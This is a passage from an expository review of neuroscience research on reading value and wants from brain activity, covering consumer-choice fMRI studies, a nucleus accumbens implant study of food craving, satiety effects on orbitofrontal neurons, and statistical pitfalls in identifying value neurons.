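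Knutson and colleagues used activity in all three regions to predict purchases with 60 per cent accuracy. Chance was 50 per cent because they had randomly removed trials until each participant had as many purchases as refusals. In the original data, always predicting "no" would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. If the predictions were 60 per cent accurate for purchases and refusals alike, only 39 per cent of predicted purchases in the original data would be actual purchases (0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.39), a modest improvement on the 30 per cent expected from random selection.

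After the scan, participants rated how much they wanted each product and said what they would pay for it. Knutson and colleagues compared how well these answers and the brain activity accounted for purchases, using pseudo-R², a measure of fit where higher values are better.

| Information used | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Brain activity | 0.105 |
| Participants' own ratings | 0.528 |
| Both | 0.533 |

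Participants' ratings predicted purchases far better than their brain scans did. Adding the scans to the ratings produced a statistically significant but tiny improvement. The experiment nevertheless has a reputation for showing the opposite. *Implicit IAT Measures and Neurophysiological fNIRS Markers in Response to High-Engagement Advertising*, for example, cites it as evidence that brain activity predicted purchases more accurately than ratings alone.

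The comparison favours the ratings somewhat, because participants gave them after making their choices. Someone who has just decided to buy a lamp may rate it more highly to be consistent. The researchers therefore left the ratings out of the test that reached 60 per cent accuracy. Ratings collected before the shopping would make a fairer comparison and would probably predict choices less well, but they would have to lose most of their predictive power to do no better than the scan. Knutson and colleagues suggest that scanning may be most useful when what people say differs from what they do.

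### Forecasts from scans without a choice

Knutson's participants knew they were about to choose, so their brain activity could have reflected the process of deciding. Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from non-choice*, removed the decision from the scan. Participants looked at 20 consumer goods in the scanner, one at a time. Afterwards, outside the scanner, they chose between the goods in each of the 190 possible pairs, twice. This gave 380 choices, and random guessing would predict about half of them correctly.

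Activity in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex during the passive viewing predicted the later choices. Levy and colleagues had chosen these regions in advance, rather than for their success at predicting. They conclude that these areas represent value in a similar way whether or not a person has to choose. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to read wants from the brain, because it suggests they could do so even when a creature is not making a decision.

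Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) applied the same idea to a problem in economics, where researchers sometimes need to know what people would choose but have no choices to observe. They built statistical models that related choices to brain responses recorded when people were not choosing. In the published version, *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014), they used the models to predict choices about new items and the choices of new groups of people. Predicting for new people is harder because brains differ. It also matters most in practice, because a model that requires data on a person's choices is little help when no such data exist.

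Neither result is a reason to scan people instead of asking them what they want. A person who can look at an object while being scanned can also say how much they want it, and in Knutson's experiment ratings predicted choices much better than brain activity did. Passive scanning is easier to justify for individuals who can't answer, or whose answers we don't trust.

The passive signal may also be unreliable. Motoki, Sugiura and Kawashima (2019), in *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products*, found that the ventral striatum responded to the value of both pleasurable and practical goods when people were judging that value. When the task didn't involve judging value, they found no significant signal common to the two kinds of goods. They could have missed a weak common signal, but an experimenter shouldn't assume that the ventral striatum responds to the value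 of everything a person sees.

The ventral striatum isn't always the best predictor, either. In *Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012), the striatum responded more strongly to food packages that people preferred. But the patterns that predicted choices between two packages, with up to 61.2 per cent accuracy, were in the superior frontal gyrus and a visual area. The visual area may have been responding to the packages' appearance rather than their value, as the visual cortex did with the symbols in Witkowski's experiment.

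The best case for scanning people's brains rather than asking them what they want comes from predicting the choices of crowds. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, participants looked at crowdfunding projects for eight seconds and then decided whether to fund them. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex was higher before they chose to fund a project. The title, however, compares brain activity and behavior as forecasts of how projects fare with the public. A brain signal could be useful for that even if each participant's own answer were the better guide to what that participant wanted.

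### Recordings during food craving

Electrodes in the nucleus accumbens can track a person's wants outside the laboratory. In *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating*, Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues (2022) implanted them in two women with severe obesity and binge eating disorder, to look for slow rhythms in the summed voltage of the tissue. *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that in mice, such rhythms grow stronger in the accumbens shell when appetite is heightened, and neurons there fire more.

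In the laboratory, the researchers lowered each woman's mood and then offered her a 5,000-calorie buffet of her favourite foods. The rhythms in the left accumbens strengthened in the two seconds before a bite of the buffet, but not before a bite of an ordinary meal. At home, the women swiped a magnet over the implant to save a recording when they craved food, were hungry or were relaxed. In the second patient's left accumbens, average power was 0.58 during craving without hunger, 0.27 during hunger and 0.19 when she was relaxed, so the signal was not just a measure of hunger. On her right side, the three conditions did not differ significantly.

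The signal was much less reliable as a detector. The implant flagged brief increases in the rhythms, and the researchers checked whether power was higher at those moments than in the surrounding two minutes.

| | Craving recordings | Ordinary waking recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 67 of 90 detections (74%) | 84 of 133 (63%) |
| Patient 2 | 30 of 39 (77%) | 22 of 48 (46%) |

If craving and ordinary detections were equally common, a confirmed increase would mean craving about 54 per cent of the time in the first patient and 63 per cent in the second. In everyday life, craving is much rarer. Before treatment, the women had reported only four or five episodes of uncontrolled eating a week. The implant later responded to detections with electrical stimulation about 400 times a day, so most detections can't have been warnings of an episode, even if the stimulation prevented some. The rhythms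 also occur in sleep, so the researchers turned the stimulation off at night.

*Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide* (Choi, Nho and colleagues, 2025) followed a third patient and compared her with the first two. She was taking tirzepatide, a diabetes and obesity drug that imitates two gut hormones, and received no stimulation during the study. In months two to four after surgery, she reported five episodes of severe preoccupation with food. In months five to seven she reported eleven, seven of them in the last month, even though she was by then on the maximum dose.

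In the quiet months, she still had occasional severe cravings, but the rhythms were no stronger during cravings than when she was relaxed. From the fifth month, the rhythms were stronger during cravings. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest that the signal marks a period in which cravings are likely, rather than each craving as it happens.

The statistics make the change look more certain than it is. The p-value for the left accumbens in the later months is about 10⁻²², but the analysis treated each five-second piece of a recording as a separate observation. The 202 craving pieces came from only six recordings, and pieces of the same recording tend to resemble one another. The quiet months had just four craving recordings. The researchers could not take the patient off the drug to see what happened, and they acknowledge that recovery from surgery or some unrelated change in her behaviour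 could explain the results.

The researchers used all three patients' own craving ratings to decide which recordings showed craving, so the signal could not prove more accurate than a patient's own report of whether she craved food at that moment. It could improve on her report only by giving an earlier warning. In the third patient, the signal returned in the fifth month, and an analysis of the timing suggested that it preceded her cravings by about seven weeks. If so, it provided a warning she could not have given herself, but the evidence comes from a single relapse in one person.

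## How hunger, thirst and satiety change the readout

A large meal makes food worth less to a rat without changing what the rat has learned about that food. Anyone who decodes value therefore has to distinguish a change in what the animal has learned from a change in its drives.

### Value as a sum over drives

A simple formula separates the two:

V = Σ (D × m), summed over all drives

Here D is the current level of a drive, from 0 to 10, and m is how fully the outcome satisfies that drive, from 0 to 1. (Rubicon also weights outcomes by drives.) The table shows the calculation, with invented numbers, for a rat before and after a meal of dry food, which removes most of its hunger but makes it thirstier.

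| Outcome | Meets hunger | Meets thirst | Value before the meal (hunger 8, thirst 2) | Value after the meal (hunger 1, thirst 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry food | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Melon | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

For example, melon is worth 8 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.4 before the meal. The meal reverses the ranking of food and water, although the rat has learned nothing new about either.

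An experimenter who knows the rat's hunger and thirst levels needs two readings to work out how much it wants melon as food and how much as drink. Let a be melon's value per unit of hunger and b its value per unit of thirst. Before the meal, hunger is 8 and thirst is 2, so a reading of 4.4 means 8a + 2b = 4.4. After the meal, hunger is 1 and thirst is 5, so a reading of 3.4 means a + 5b = 3.4. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. This works only if the balance between hunger and thirst changes between readings. If both had halved, the second reading would have been 2.2, which adds no information.

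### Feeding a monkey one food until it is full

Neurons in the OFC don't behave as the formula predicts for a single hunger drive, where a meal lowers the value of every food in the same proportion. Critchley and Rolls (1996), in *Hunger and Satiety Modify the Responses of Olfactory and Visual Neurons*, recorded from three macaques before and after feeding them their fill of one food, usually blackcurrant juice. They scored each monkey's behaviour from +2, when it reached for the juice and licked avidly, to −2, when it pushed the juice away.

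One neuron initially fired at 26.7 spikes per second to the smell of blackcurrant and 29 to the smell of banana. Once the monkey was full of juice, the blackcurrant response fell to 17, the neuron's resting rate, while the banana response rose to 36. Seven of the nine neurons tested with smells showed a significant drop specific to the food the monkey had eaten, as did eight of the nine tested with the sight of food. The average response to that food fell to about 30 per cent of its original level, excluding one neuron in each group that satiety did not affect.

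This effect is called *sensory-specific satiety*. Its advantage, according to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, is that an animal moves on to other foods and so gets a wider range of nutrients. To include it in the formula, we can multiply V by a separate factor for each food, which starts at 1 and falls as the animal eats that food. An experimenter then needs to know what the animal last ate, as well as how hungry it is.

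Satiety can also change a neuron's responses to sight, smell and taste in different directions. One neuron responded to the sight, smell and taste of food. After the monkey had drunk its fill of blackcurrant juice, the neuron responded less to the sight and smell of banana but much more to its taste. A decoder that relied on this neuron would have given banana a lower value when the monkey looked at it and a higher one when the monkey ate it.

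### Devaluation in people

Gottfried, O'Doherty and Dolan, in *Encoding Predictive Reward Value in Human Amygdala and Orbitofrontal Cortex*, looked for a similar effect with fMRI. Participants learned that two arbitrary pictures predicted two food odours, and the researchers then devalued one odour. Responses to its picture fell in the amygdala and OFC, while responses to the other picture stayed largely the same. This difference suggests that the drop was not due to general tiredness or boredom, which would have reduced both responses.

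The amygdala result is a little surprising, because *Hippocampal Discoveries* reports that satiety has less clear effects on single neurons in the monkey amygdala than in the hypothalamus. The two findings are compatible, because an average over many cells can fall even if few of them follow satiety closely.

Devaluation can also change the pattern that shows which reward a person expects. Howard and Kahnt tested this in *Identity-Specific Reward Representations in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Modulated by Selective Devaluation* (2017). Hungry participants chose the strong versions of two food odours they liked equally. After eating a meal that matched one of the odours, they shifted towards the weak version of that odour but kept choosing the strong version of the other. In the rear part of the lateral OFC, the identity pattern changed only for the odour of the meal. Changes in the coupling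 between the OFC and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicted how much the meal affected each participant's choices.

This is a problem for identity decoding, because a decoder trained on hungry people might fail to recognise that someone who has just eaten pizza expects more, even though that person knows it is coming. Satiety had the opposite effect in Hart and colleagues' rats, perhaps because the flavours had not mattered to them before.

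Some of the change after a meal may be in perception rather than value. In *Olfactory perceptual decision-making is biased by motivational state*, people smelled mixtures of a food and a non-food odour, such as pizza and pine. After a meal that matched the food odour, they were less likely to judge the mixture as mainly food, and the brain's response to it also changed. However, Perszyk, Davis and Small (2023), in *Olfactory decoding is positively associated with ad libitum food intake*, decoded food versus non-food odours more accurately from the amygdala and the primary olfactory cortex when people were full, so a decoder can detect food well even in someone who doesn't want to eat.

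A meal doesn't automatically update a food's value. Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015), in *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, temporarily inactivated parts of the orbitofrontal cortex in macaques. The monkeys updated a food's value only if the rear part was active while they ate their fill. After that, they could choose correctly with the rear part inactivated. The front part was necessary during the choice but not during the meal. An experimenter therefore can't assume that an animal's value signals have updated just because it has eaten.

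What people say about a food can also differ from what they choose. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes an experiment in which magnetic stimulation disrupted the OFC network in people. They continued to choose cues for a devalued odour, although the stimulation had not affected their ratings of the odours. Some reward signals don't change with satiety. One is the reward positivity, a response recorded from the scalp, according to the title *The reward positivity is insensitive to reinforcer devaluation*. This response could show that a reward had arrived, but not whether the person still wanted it.

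### Thirst across the mouse brain

So far, the experimenter has had to infer the animal's drive state from its recent meals, but it may also be possible to decode the drive from brain activity. In *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, Allen, Chen and colleagues recorded 23,881 neurons from 34 brain regions in 21 mice. One odour meant that licking a spout would produce water, and another meant that it would not. After a couple of hundred trials, the mice had drunk enough and stopped responding. The researchers then presented the odours several dozen more times.

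In 35 per cent of the neurons, the firing rate just before the odour arrived was related to whether the mouse was thirsty or sated. Of these neurons, 3,811 fired more when the mouse was sated and 4,584 fired less, so much of the signal would cancel out if their activity were averaged together. The researchers could decode thirst from regions throughout the brain using only the activity before the odour.

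In thirsty mice, most regions carried information about which odour the mouse had just smelled. In sated mice, decoding accuracy fell to near chance in much of the brain, although the olfactory regions still distinguished the two odours. Allen and colleagues infer that satiety stops the signal from spreading far beyond the sensory regions.

But the decoder was trained only on thirsty trials, so it could have failed on sated trials either because the information was gone or because it had taken a different form. The neurons also responded more weakly and briefly to the odour in sated mice, which favours the first explanation, but a decoder trained on sated trials would be a better test.

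Thirst declined over each session, so a "thirst" decoder might have detected tiredness or the passage of time instead. To check, the researchers used light to activate thirst-sensing neurons in mice that had drunk their fill. The mice started licking for water again, and about 70 per cent of the neurons related to thirst shifted back towards their earlier firing rates. Tiredness or the passage of time would not explain this reversal.

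During this artificial thirst, decoders classified the mice as thirsty from activity in the OFC but as sated from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which may have had information about how much the mice had recently drunk. The mice were behaving as if thirsty but were not short of water, so these results suggest that a drive readout from a single region can be misleading. Each region's result comes from only two or three recordings.

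### Hungry and thirsty at once

Allen and colleagues leave open whether the signal they found was specific to thirst or reflected general arousal. One way to tell these apart is to study an animal with two strong needs. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave mice deprived of both food and water a choice between a spout of liquid food and a spout of water. An odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which it got.

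The mice chose the same thing many times in a row and then suddenly switched. They neither satisfied one need completely before turning to the other nor alternated as each need overtook the other. When hunger and thirst were about equal, they repeated their previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Greater thirst relative to hunger made water more likely, but the previous choice was a better predictor than the two needs. The drive-weighted formula therefore describes these mice's average choices but not their next choice.

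Richman and colleagues recorded from hundreds of neurons at once and analysed their activity in the second before each odour. The mouse could not know then when the next odour would come or whether it would signal a reward. About 20 per cent of the neurons carried information about the mouse's next choice. These neurons were spread across the brain, but there was more information in the hypothalamus and midbrain than in the cortex.

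The researchers used a linear classifier to combine the neurons into a single number, which shows whether the activity is closer to its usual state before water choices or before food choices. In its simplest form, this is

g = w·(r − c)

where r is the list of firing rates, w is the average before water choices minus the average before food choices, and c is the midpoint between those averages. Take two invented neurons that fire at 12 and 4 before water choices and at 6 and 8 before food choices. Then w = (6, −4) and c = (9, 6). If they fire at 11 and 5, g = 6 × 2 + (−4) × (−1) = 16, which points to water. If they fire at 9 and 5, g is only 4, close to the boundary at zero.

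In the mice, g stayed on one side of zero throughout a run of similar choices, even on trials when no reward was available. Just before a switch, it predicted the choice poorly, and a switch was likely when g was near zero. This suggests that g was not merely an after-effect of the last reward, which should have been as strong before a switch as at any other time. Small movements also predicted the choice, but less well than the neurons did.

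To explain the sudden switches, Richman and colleagues compare the brain's activity to a particle moving about a landscape with a well for food and a well for water:

change in position = −k × slope × time step + noise

In the model, hunger deepens the food well and thirst deepens the water well, while eating and drinking make them shallower. The particle usually stays in one well, but noise sometimes carries it into the other. With three fitted parameters, the model reproduced how long the mice kept to one choice. It also correctly predicted that the mice would be more likely to switch after a longer wait.

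The researchers then activated thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time, with no spout or odour present. On average, activity moved towards the water side, but on some attempts it didn't obviously change, so the extra thirst made a switch of goal more likely but not certain.

It is difficult to read what an animal wants from g, because g shows the current goal and not the strength of each drive. The run lengths fit a chance of about 6 per cent that the mouse switches at each choice. At that rate, a mouse that has just chosen water has a 54 per cent chance (0.94¹⁰) of choosing it ten more times in a row. All ten readings could then point to water even if the mouse were equally hungry and thirsty.

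### Food and company

Animals also want things that meet no bodily need, such as company. Jennings, Kim and colleagues imaged OFC neurons in mice as they drank a high-calorie liquid and as a young mouse approached them (*Interacting neural ensembles in orbitofrontal cortex for social and feeding behaviour*). Of 3,235 cells in 11 mice, 822 responded to feeding, 331 to the young mouse and 190 to both.

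The feeding and social groups overlap more than chance would produce, although Jennings and colleagues describe them as distinct. Unrelated responses would overlap in about 84 cells if the feeding and social counts include the 190 cells that showed both, and in about 163 if they don't. One possible reason for the excess is that some cells give a clearer signal under the microscope, which would make any response easier to detect.

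Feeding cells and social cells affected behaviour differently. When the researchers used light to activate 20 feeding cells in each mouse as food arrived, the mice spent more time licking. This did not happen with an empty spout or with saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, so the cells were not just producing licking movements. Activating 20 social cells reduced licking, but only in the first two minutes (p = 0.04). Activating cells that had responded to neither food nor company made no difference.

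Karl Deisseroth, who led the research, describes the feeding and social cells as "otherwise indistinguishable" in Medical Xpress (2019). An experimenter has to record a cell during both feeding and social contact to know which kind it is. Someone who recorded only during meals would see little activity in most of the social cells and might conclude that they had nothing to do with what the mouse wanted.

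The choice between food and company also depends on how recently the animal ate. According to *Oxytocin facilitates social behavior of female rats via selective modulation of interneurons*, well-fed rats typically prefer company, and a day without food increases their interest in food. The rats in *Cortical and subcortical activities during food rewards versus social interaction in rats* consistently preferred food. We can't generalize either preference to all rats without knowing how hungry the tested rats were.

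### Wants that a quiet drive hides

In the formula, an outcome has zero value when every drive it meets is at zero, however well it would meet them. The readout is then the same as for an outcome the animal has never cared about. Even if hunger is at 0.1, dry food is worth only 0.1, which a decoder with a typical error of 0.2 could not reliably distinguish from zero.

A low reading is therefore hard to interpret without an independent measure of the drive, such as the time since the animal last ate or the amount it then eats when offered food. Richman and colleagues used the second method. They measured hunger and thirst at each point by how much more food and water the mouse consumed before it stopped, but this measure is available only after the session.

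A better test is to raise the drive and take another reading. If hunger rises from 0.1 to 8, the value of dry food rises to 8, while the value of an outcome unrelated to hunger stays the same. Withholding food raises hunger slowly, and stimulating the right neurons can raise it within seconds. But the experimenter has to know that a drive exists to raise it deliberately. Tests with food and water alone would never have revealed that a mouse also wants company.

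## Whether a decoded signal is value and whether the brain uses it

Hunger makes food more valuable to a rat, but it can also make the rat more alert, so a decoder meant to detect value may detect alertness instead. Even if the decoder does detect value, the rat may not use that signal to choose. Similarly, a thermometer under a car's bonnet gives a rough idea of how hard the engine is working, but the heat it measures doesn't move the car.

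### Signals that resemble value

*Salience* is how strongly something attracts attention. A bigger reward has more value and more salience, while a worse punishment has less value but more salience. Paton and colleagues separated the two by switching an image from predicting a drink to predicting a puff of air, so that it lost its value but still mattered to the monkey. About half of the amygdala neurons responded differently after the switch. Neurons that encoded only salience should have changed little, unless the drink and the puff differed a lot in salience. Bissonette and colleagues used a threat of punishment to separate value from salience in the ventral striatum.

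A decoder may also be recognising a particular outcome rather than its place on a scale of value. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, raise this problem for the decoder that Rich and Wallis used to follow single decisions. That decoder could have sorted the pictures into their four values from four unrelated patterns, much as a program can tell four faces apart without ranking them.

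Hayden and Niv suggest showing two pictures together, each worth 0.05 millilitres of juice, and checking whether the activity resembles the pattern for one picture worth 0.10. They knew of no one who had tried it. This test would rule out a code for the pictures, but not a code for the volume of juice. Combining two different juices with a known exchange rate would rule out volume too. The bundle experiments in Wolfram Schultz's laboratory come close to this.

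Planned actions cause trouble because animals usually choose the better option. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, show an example from a rat. The neuron fired differently before left and right choices. It therefore also fired differently when the left option was worth more than the right, since those were mostly trials on which the rat went left. To separate the two, Miller and colleagues calculated how much each variable adds to a model that already contains all the others:

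CPD = (error without the variable − error with it) / error without the variable

The coefficient of partial determination (CPD) is the fraction by which adding a variable to a model reduces its error, measured as the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual spike counts. If a model containing the rat's choice had an error of 100, and adding value lowered it to 98, the CPD for value would be 2 per cent. For this neuron, the difference in value added nothing once the model included the choice.

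Confidence is harder to separate from value, because an animal is often surest of its choice when the chosen option is very good. An experimenter can separate them by keeping the chosen option the same and changing the alternative. If a monkey chooses an offer worth 8 over one worth 2, it should be more confident than if it chooses the same offer over one worth 7, but a cell that encodes chosen value should fire equally in both cases. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad compared variables and found that chosen value explained cell responses better than the difference between the offers did. A more direct test would measure confidence itself, for instance by how long an animal will wait for a reward it may not get.

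The last alternative is position in a map of the task. Robert Wilson, Niv and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the OFC represents where an animal is in a task, including facts the animal can't see and has to infer. If one of two water ports is currently the good one, a neuron that encodes "the left port is good" will correlate with the value of going left. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, defend the related view that the OFC represents the structure of the task, which the brain then uses to predict outcomes, including valuable ones. They point out that animals can manage without the OFC when they have experienced the relevant values directly.

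Miller and colleagues' recordings count against a narrow version of the map theory, in which OFC activity represents the hidden state of the task. Their rats had to work out which port was currently the good one, so on this theory OFC should have signaled the good port throughout each trial. The closest variable to this that they measured appeared only weakly and briefly. But the human evidence for hidden states comes from areas nearer the midline, which may correspond to a part of the rat brain they did not record.

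A value decoder could work well using signals that encode the structure of the task instead of value, as long as the task stayed the same. If the experimenter replaced the water at the left port with something bitter, a neuron that encoded which port delivers a drink might keep firing as before, and the decoder would output a high value for a port the animal no longer wanted.

### Whether the brain computes value at all

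Hayden and Niv also question whether there is usually any value signal to find. They define value as a single number that measures an item's worth on one scale for all goods and doesn't depend on the alternatives. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers but doubt that it normally does so to make choices.

Their first premise is that choosing doesn't require value. Someone choosing between two flats could compare the rents, take the cheaper one if it is much cheaper, and otherwise compare the sizes, without ever giving either flat an overall score. In laboratory studies where people decide which facts to look at, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, instead of adding up the features of each option. Rules of this kind also reproduce many of the odd choices that people make between gambles.

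An animal can learn which action to take without learning what each action is worth. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. One standard learning method strengthens an action when its result is better than expected and weakens it when the result is worse. The strengths may end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but the strengths don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first. A decoder could therefore recover the strengths perfectly without recovering the values.

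The second premise concerns measurement. Experimenters infer value from choices, but choices also depend on where someone is looking and on habits such as pressing the same button again. Different ways of asking people for their preferences can also produce different answers. We could treat each of these effects as a change in value, but then "value" would only redescribe the choices. Even if a neuron's activity tracked choices perfectly, it could be encoding value or merely preference, and no independent measure of value exists to tell us which.

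Third, many supposed value signals depend on which alternatives are available. In the experiment by Tremblay and Schultz (1999) that first reported such signals in the OFC, neurons responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was the better reward A, and strongly when it was the worse reward C. Hayden and Niv argue that this looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. They add that most OFC neurons show no relationship with value. When an experiment uses only three rewards, the responses of neurons that encode the rewards' identities will sometimes match the order of their values by chance.

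Finally, they cite behaviour that suggests people learn actions rather than values. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned to choose between two options that sometimes won money, and between two others that sometimes lost it. For example, the winning options might pay out 75 and 25 per cent of the time, and the losing options might lose money at the same rates. When the researchers later mixed the pairs, people tended to prefer the better losing option to the worse winning option, although the first loses money on average and the second gains it. This makes sense if they had learned "choose this one" and "avoid that one". They would make the same mistake if they had learned each option's value relative to the average of its pair, but those values would not be on a common scale either.

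Defenders of value coding can best answer the third premise. Range adaptation could explain why the response to B was low beside A and high beside C. But adaptation is slow, so if the experimenter mixes the pairs at random, an adapting cell should respond to B the same way regardless of the other reward, while a cell that encodes preference should change its response from trial to trial. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that responses to a reward did not depend on the other reward offered (menu invariance), as adaptation predicts. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this result but consider it an exception.

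The first premise shows that an animal could choose without value. Defenders can answer that monkeys trading juices behave as if they had a scale, and that the activity of chosen value cells follows it. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that questions the idea of a common currency, describes similar evidence from people, in whom activity in the rear of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and OFC followed the rate at which they exchanged money for a look at attractive faces. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* cites theoretical work in which the types of cell found in the OFC are enough to produce value-based decisions.

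Part of the dispute is about what counts as value. Hayden and Niv propose changing how much someone prefers an item without changing what it is worth, for instance by showing it repeatedly. A true value signal should then stay the same, but they report that activity in the OFC and related areas changes. A defender of the value interpretation could reply that if repeated viewing makes a person want the item more, its subjective value has gone up, so a value signal should change too.

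A preference signal decoded from the brain would be enough to tell which of two familiar options an animal prefers. It would be much less useful for predicting a choice between options from two different settings. In Palminteri's experiment, for example, people facing such a choice picked the option that loses money.

### When slow drift passes for value

A neuron's firing can drift over an hour for reasons unrelated to the task. Learned values also change slowly, and two slowly changing quantities will often correlate by chance. In this invented example, a neuron's spike count rises gradually from 4 to 8 over twelve trials, while the value of pressing a lever is either 2 or 8.

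| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Value, in blocks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Value, in mixed order | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

If the values come in blocks, the neuron fires 4.8 spikes on average when the lever is worth 2 and 7.2 when it is worth 8. A standard t-test gives p < 0.001, so the neuron looks like a value neuron. If the values come in the mixed order, the same twelve spike counts average exactly 6 for both values. The t-test goes wrong in the first case because it treats the twelve trials as independent. In a drifting neuron, each count is close to the one before, so the twelve counts provide much less evidence than twelve independent counts would.

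Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, found that this problem affected much of the evidence for *action values* in the striatum. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action, such as pressing the left lever. They simulated an animal learning which of two actions gave more reward over four blocks of trials. They also simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, then ran the usual analysis on the simulated behaviour and firing rates. The analysis classified 42 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. It also detected 42 per cent of simulated neurons that did encode action values, so it could not distinguish the two groups.

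Real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared the simulated action values with recordings from unrelated experiments, so any relationship had to be a coincidence. The analysis found "action values" in 36 per cent of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and in 23 per cent of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Longer experiments don't solve the problem, because with more trials a smaller correlation counts as significant, and neurons whose firing rates drift pass the test even more often.

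The paper proposes two better tests. One compares each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from many other sessions. A neuron that really encodes value should match its own session better than the others. In simulations, this test classified wandering neurons as action-value neurons only about as often as expected by chance, and it still detected 29 per cent of the real action-value neurons. When the test was applied to 214 neurons that another group had recorded in the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum of rats, the share classified as action-value neurons fell from 32 per cent to 3.6 per cent, where about 2 per cent would be expected by chance.

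The other test is to mix the trials, as in the last row of the table. The experimenter could use a different colour for each pair of reward probabilities and show the colours in random order. Once the animal has learned what each colour means, the experimenter compares the firing with the actual reward probabilities, which don't drift. In simulations, this method detected 59 per cent of real action-value neurons and wrongly included only 8.5 per cent of wandering ones. If the experimenter instead uses values estimated from the animal's choices, those still change slowly as it learns, so wandering neurons can again be mistaken for action-value neurons.

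### Policies and action values

Drift is not the only problem that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein identified. An animal's *policy* is its probability of taking each action, and it can learn a policy without learning any values. They simulated this with one number, W, which sets the probability P of taking action 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))

change in W = α(2R − 1)(a − P)

R is 1 if a reward comes and 0 if not, and a is 1 if the animal took action 1 and 0 if it took action 2. If W starts at 0, P starts at 0.5. With a learning rate α of 0.17, a reward for action 1 raises W by 0.17 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.085, and P rises to about 0.52. The simulated animal learned to prefer the better action in every block without ever calculating what either action was worth.

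Neurons that encoded P should correlate positively with the value of action 1 and negatively with the value of action 2. But spike counts are noisy, and often only one of the two correlations was significant. The usual analysis treated the non-significant correlation as proof of no correlation, and so classified 38 per cent of these policy neurons as action-value neurons.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalyzing their own earlier recordings from rats and monkeys. They used the comparison between sessions and three other tests. One of those three compared each neuron with simulated rats that learned in the same way and in the same blocks. The other two scrambled the timing of each neuron's fluctuations but kept the balance of slow and fast ones. Action-value signals in rats became less common but remained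 above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the OFC and the hippocampus. Signals for the value of the chosen action passed every test in every area they examined.

Shin and colleagues also found that the comparison between sessions can be too strict. In the invented example, suppose every session has one low block and one high block. The values on any two days would then run in either the same order or the reverse. A real value neuron's activity would match the values from other days as strongly as those from its own day, so it would fail the test. Their experiments had a milder version of this problem, because the better side of the maze always switched at the start of a new block.

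They were less able to separate action value from policy. They used the difference between the two action values to represent policy and their sum to represent how good the situation was overall. Depending on the brain area, 13 to 43 per cent of action-value neurons also followed the difference, and 26 to 63 per cent followed the sum. At most 23 per cent followed action value alone. The monkeys' neurons showed similar mixtures in an experiment where the values varied at random from trial to trial and so did not drift.

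The more recent paper *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that stimulating dopamine cells in the midbrain of mice was enough to produce action-value signals in some striatal neurons. The action values again came from a learning model, so identifying individual action-value neurons requires the same checks for drift and policy.

### Successful decoding without a link to liking

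A decoder can pass a test for value and still reveal little about how much a particular person likes something. For example, in *Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain*, by Wolfgang Pauli and colleagues, participants saw two abstract pictures in turn and then received either juice or a neutral liquid. The first picture already predicted which liquid would follow. Each of the four sessions used new first pictures, so a decoder tested on a new session could not rely on recognising them.

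A decoder could tell from activity in the lateral OFC whether the first picture predicted juice, with accuracy that was low but above chance. Participants had also rated how much they liked the pictures before and after learning. If the decoder was detecting how much they had come to like a picture, it should have been more accurate in people whose ratings had changed more in the expected direction. Accuracy was not significantly correlated with the change in ratings (correlation −0.2, p = 0.327).

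With 25 participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.55 to 0.21, so a weak positive relationship is still possible but a strong one is unlikely. The ratings were also not very sensitive, since on average they had shifted only slightly in the expected direction. Juice was always the better liquid, so the decoder may have been detecting the expectation of juice rather than of something good. If so, its accuracy would have no reason to depend on liking.

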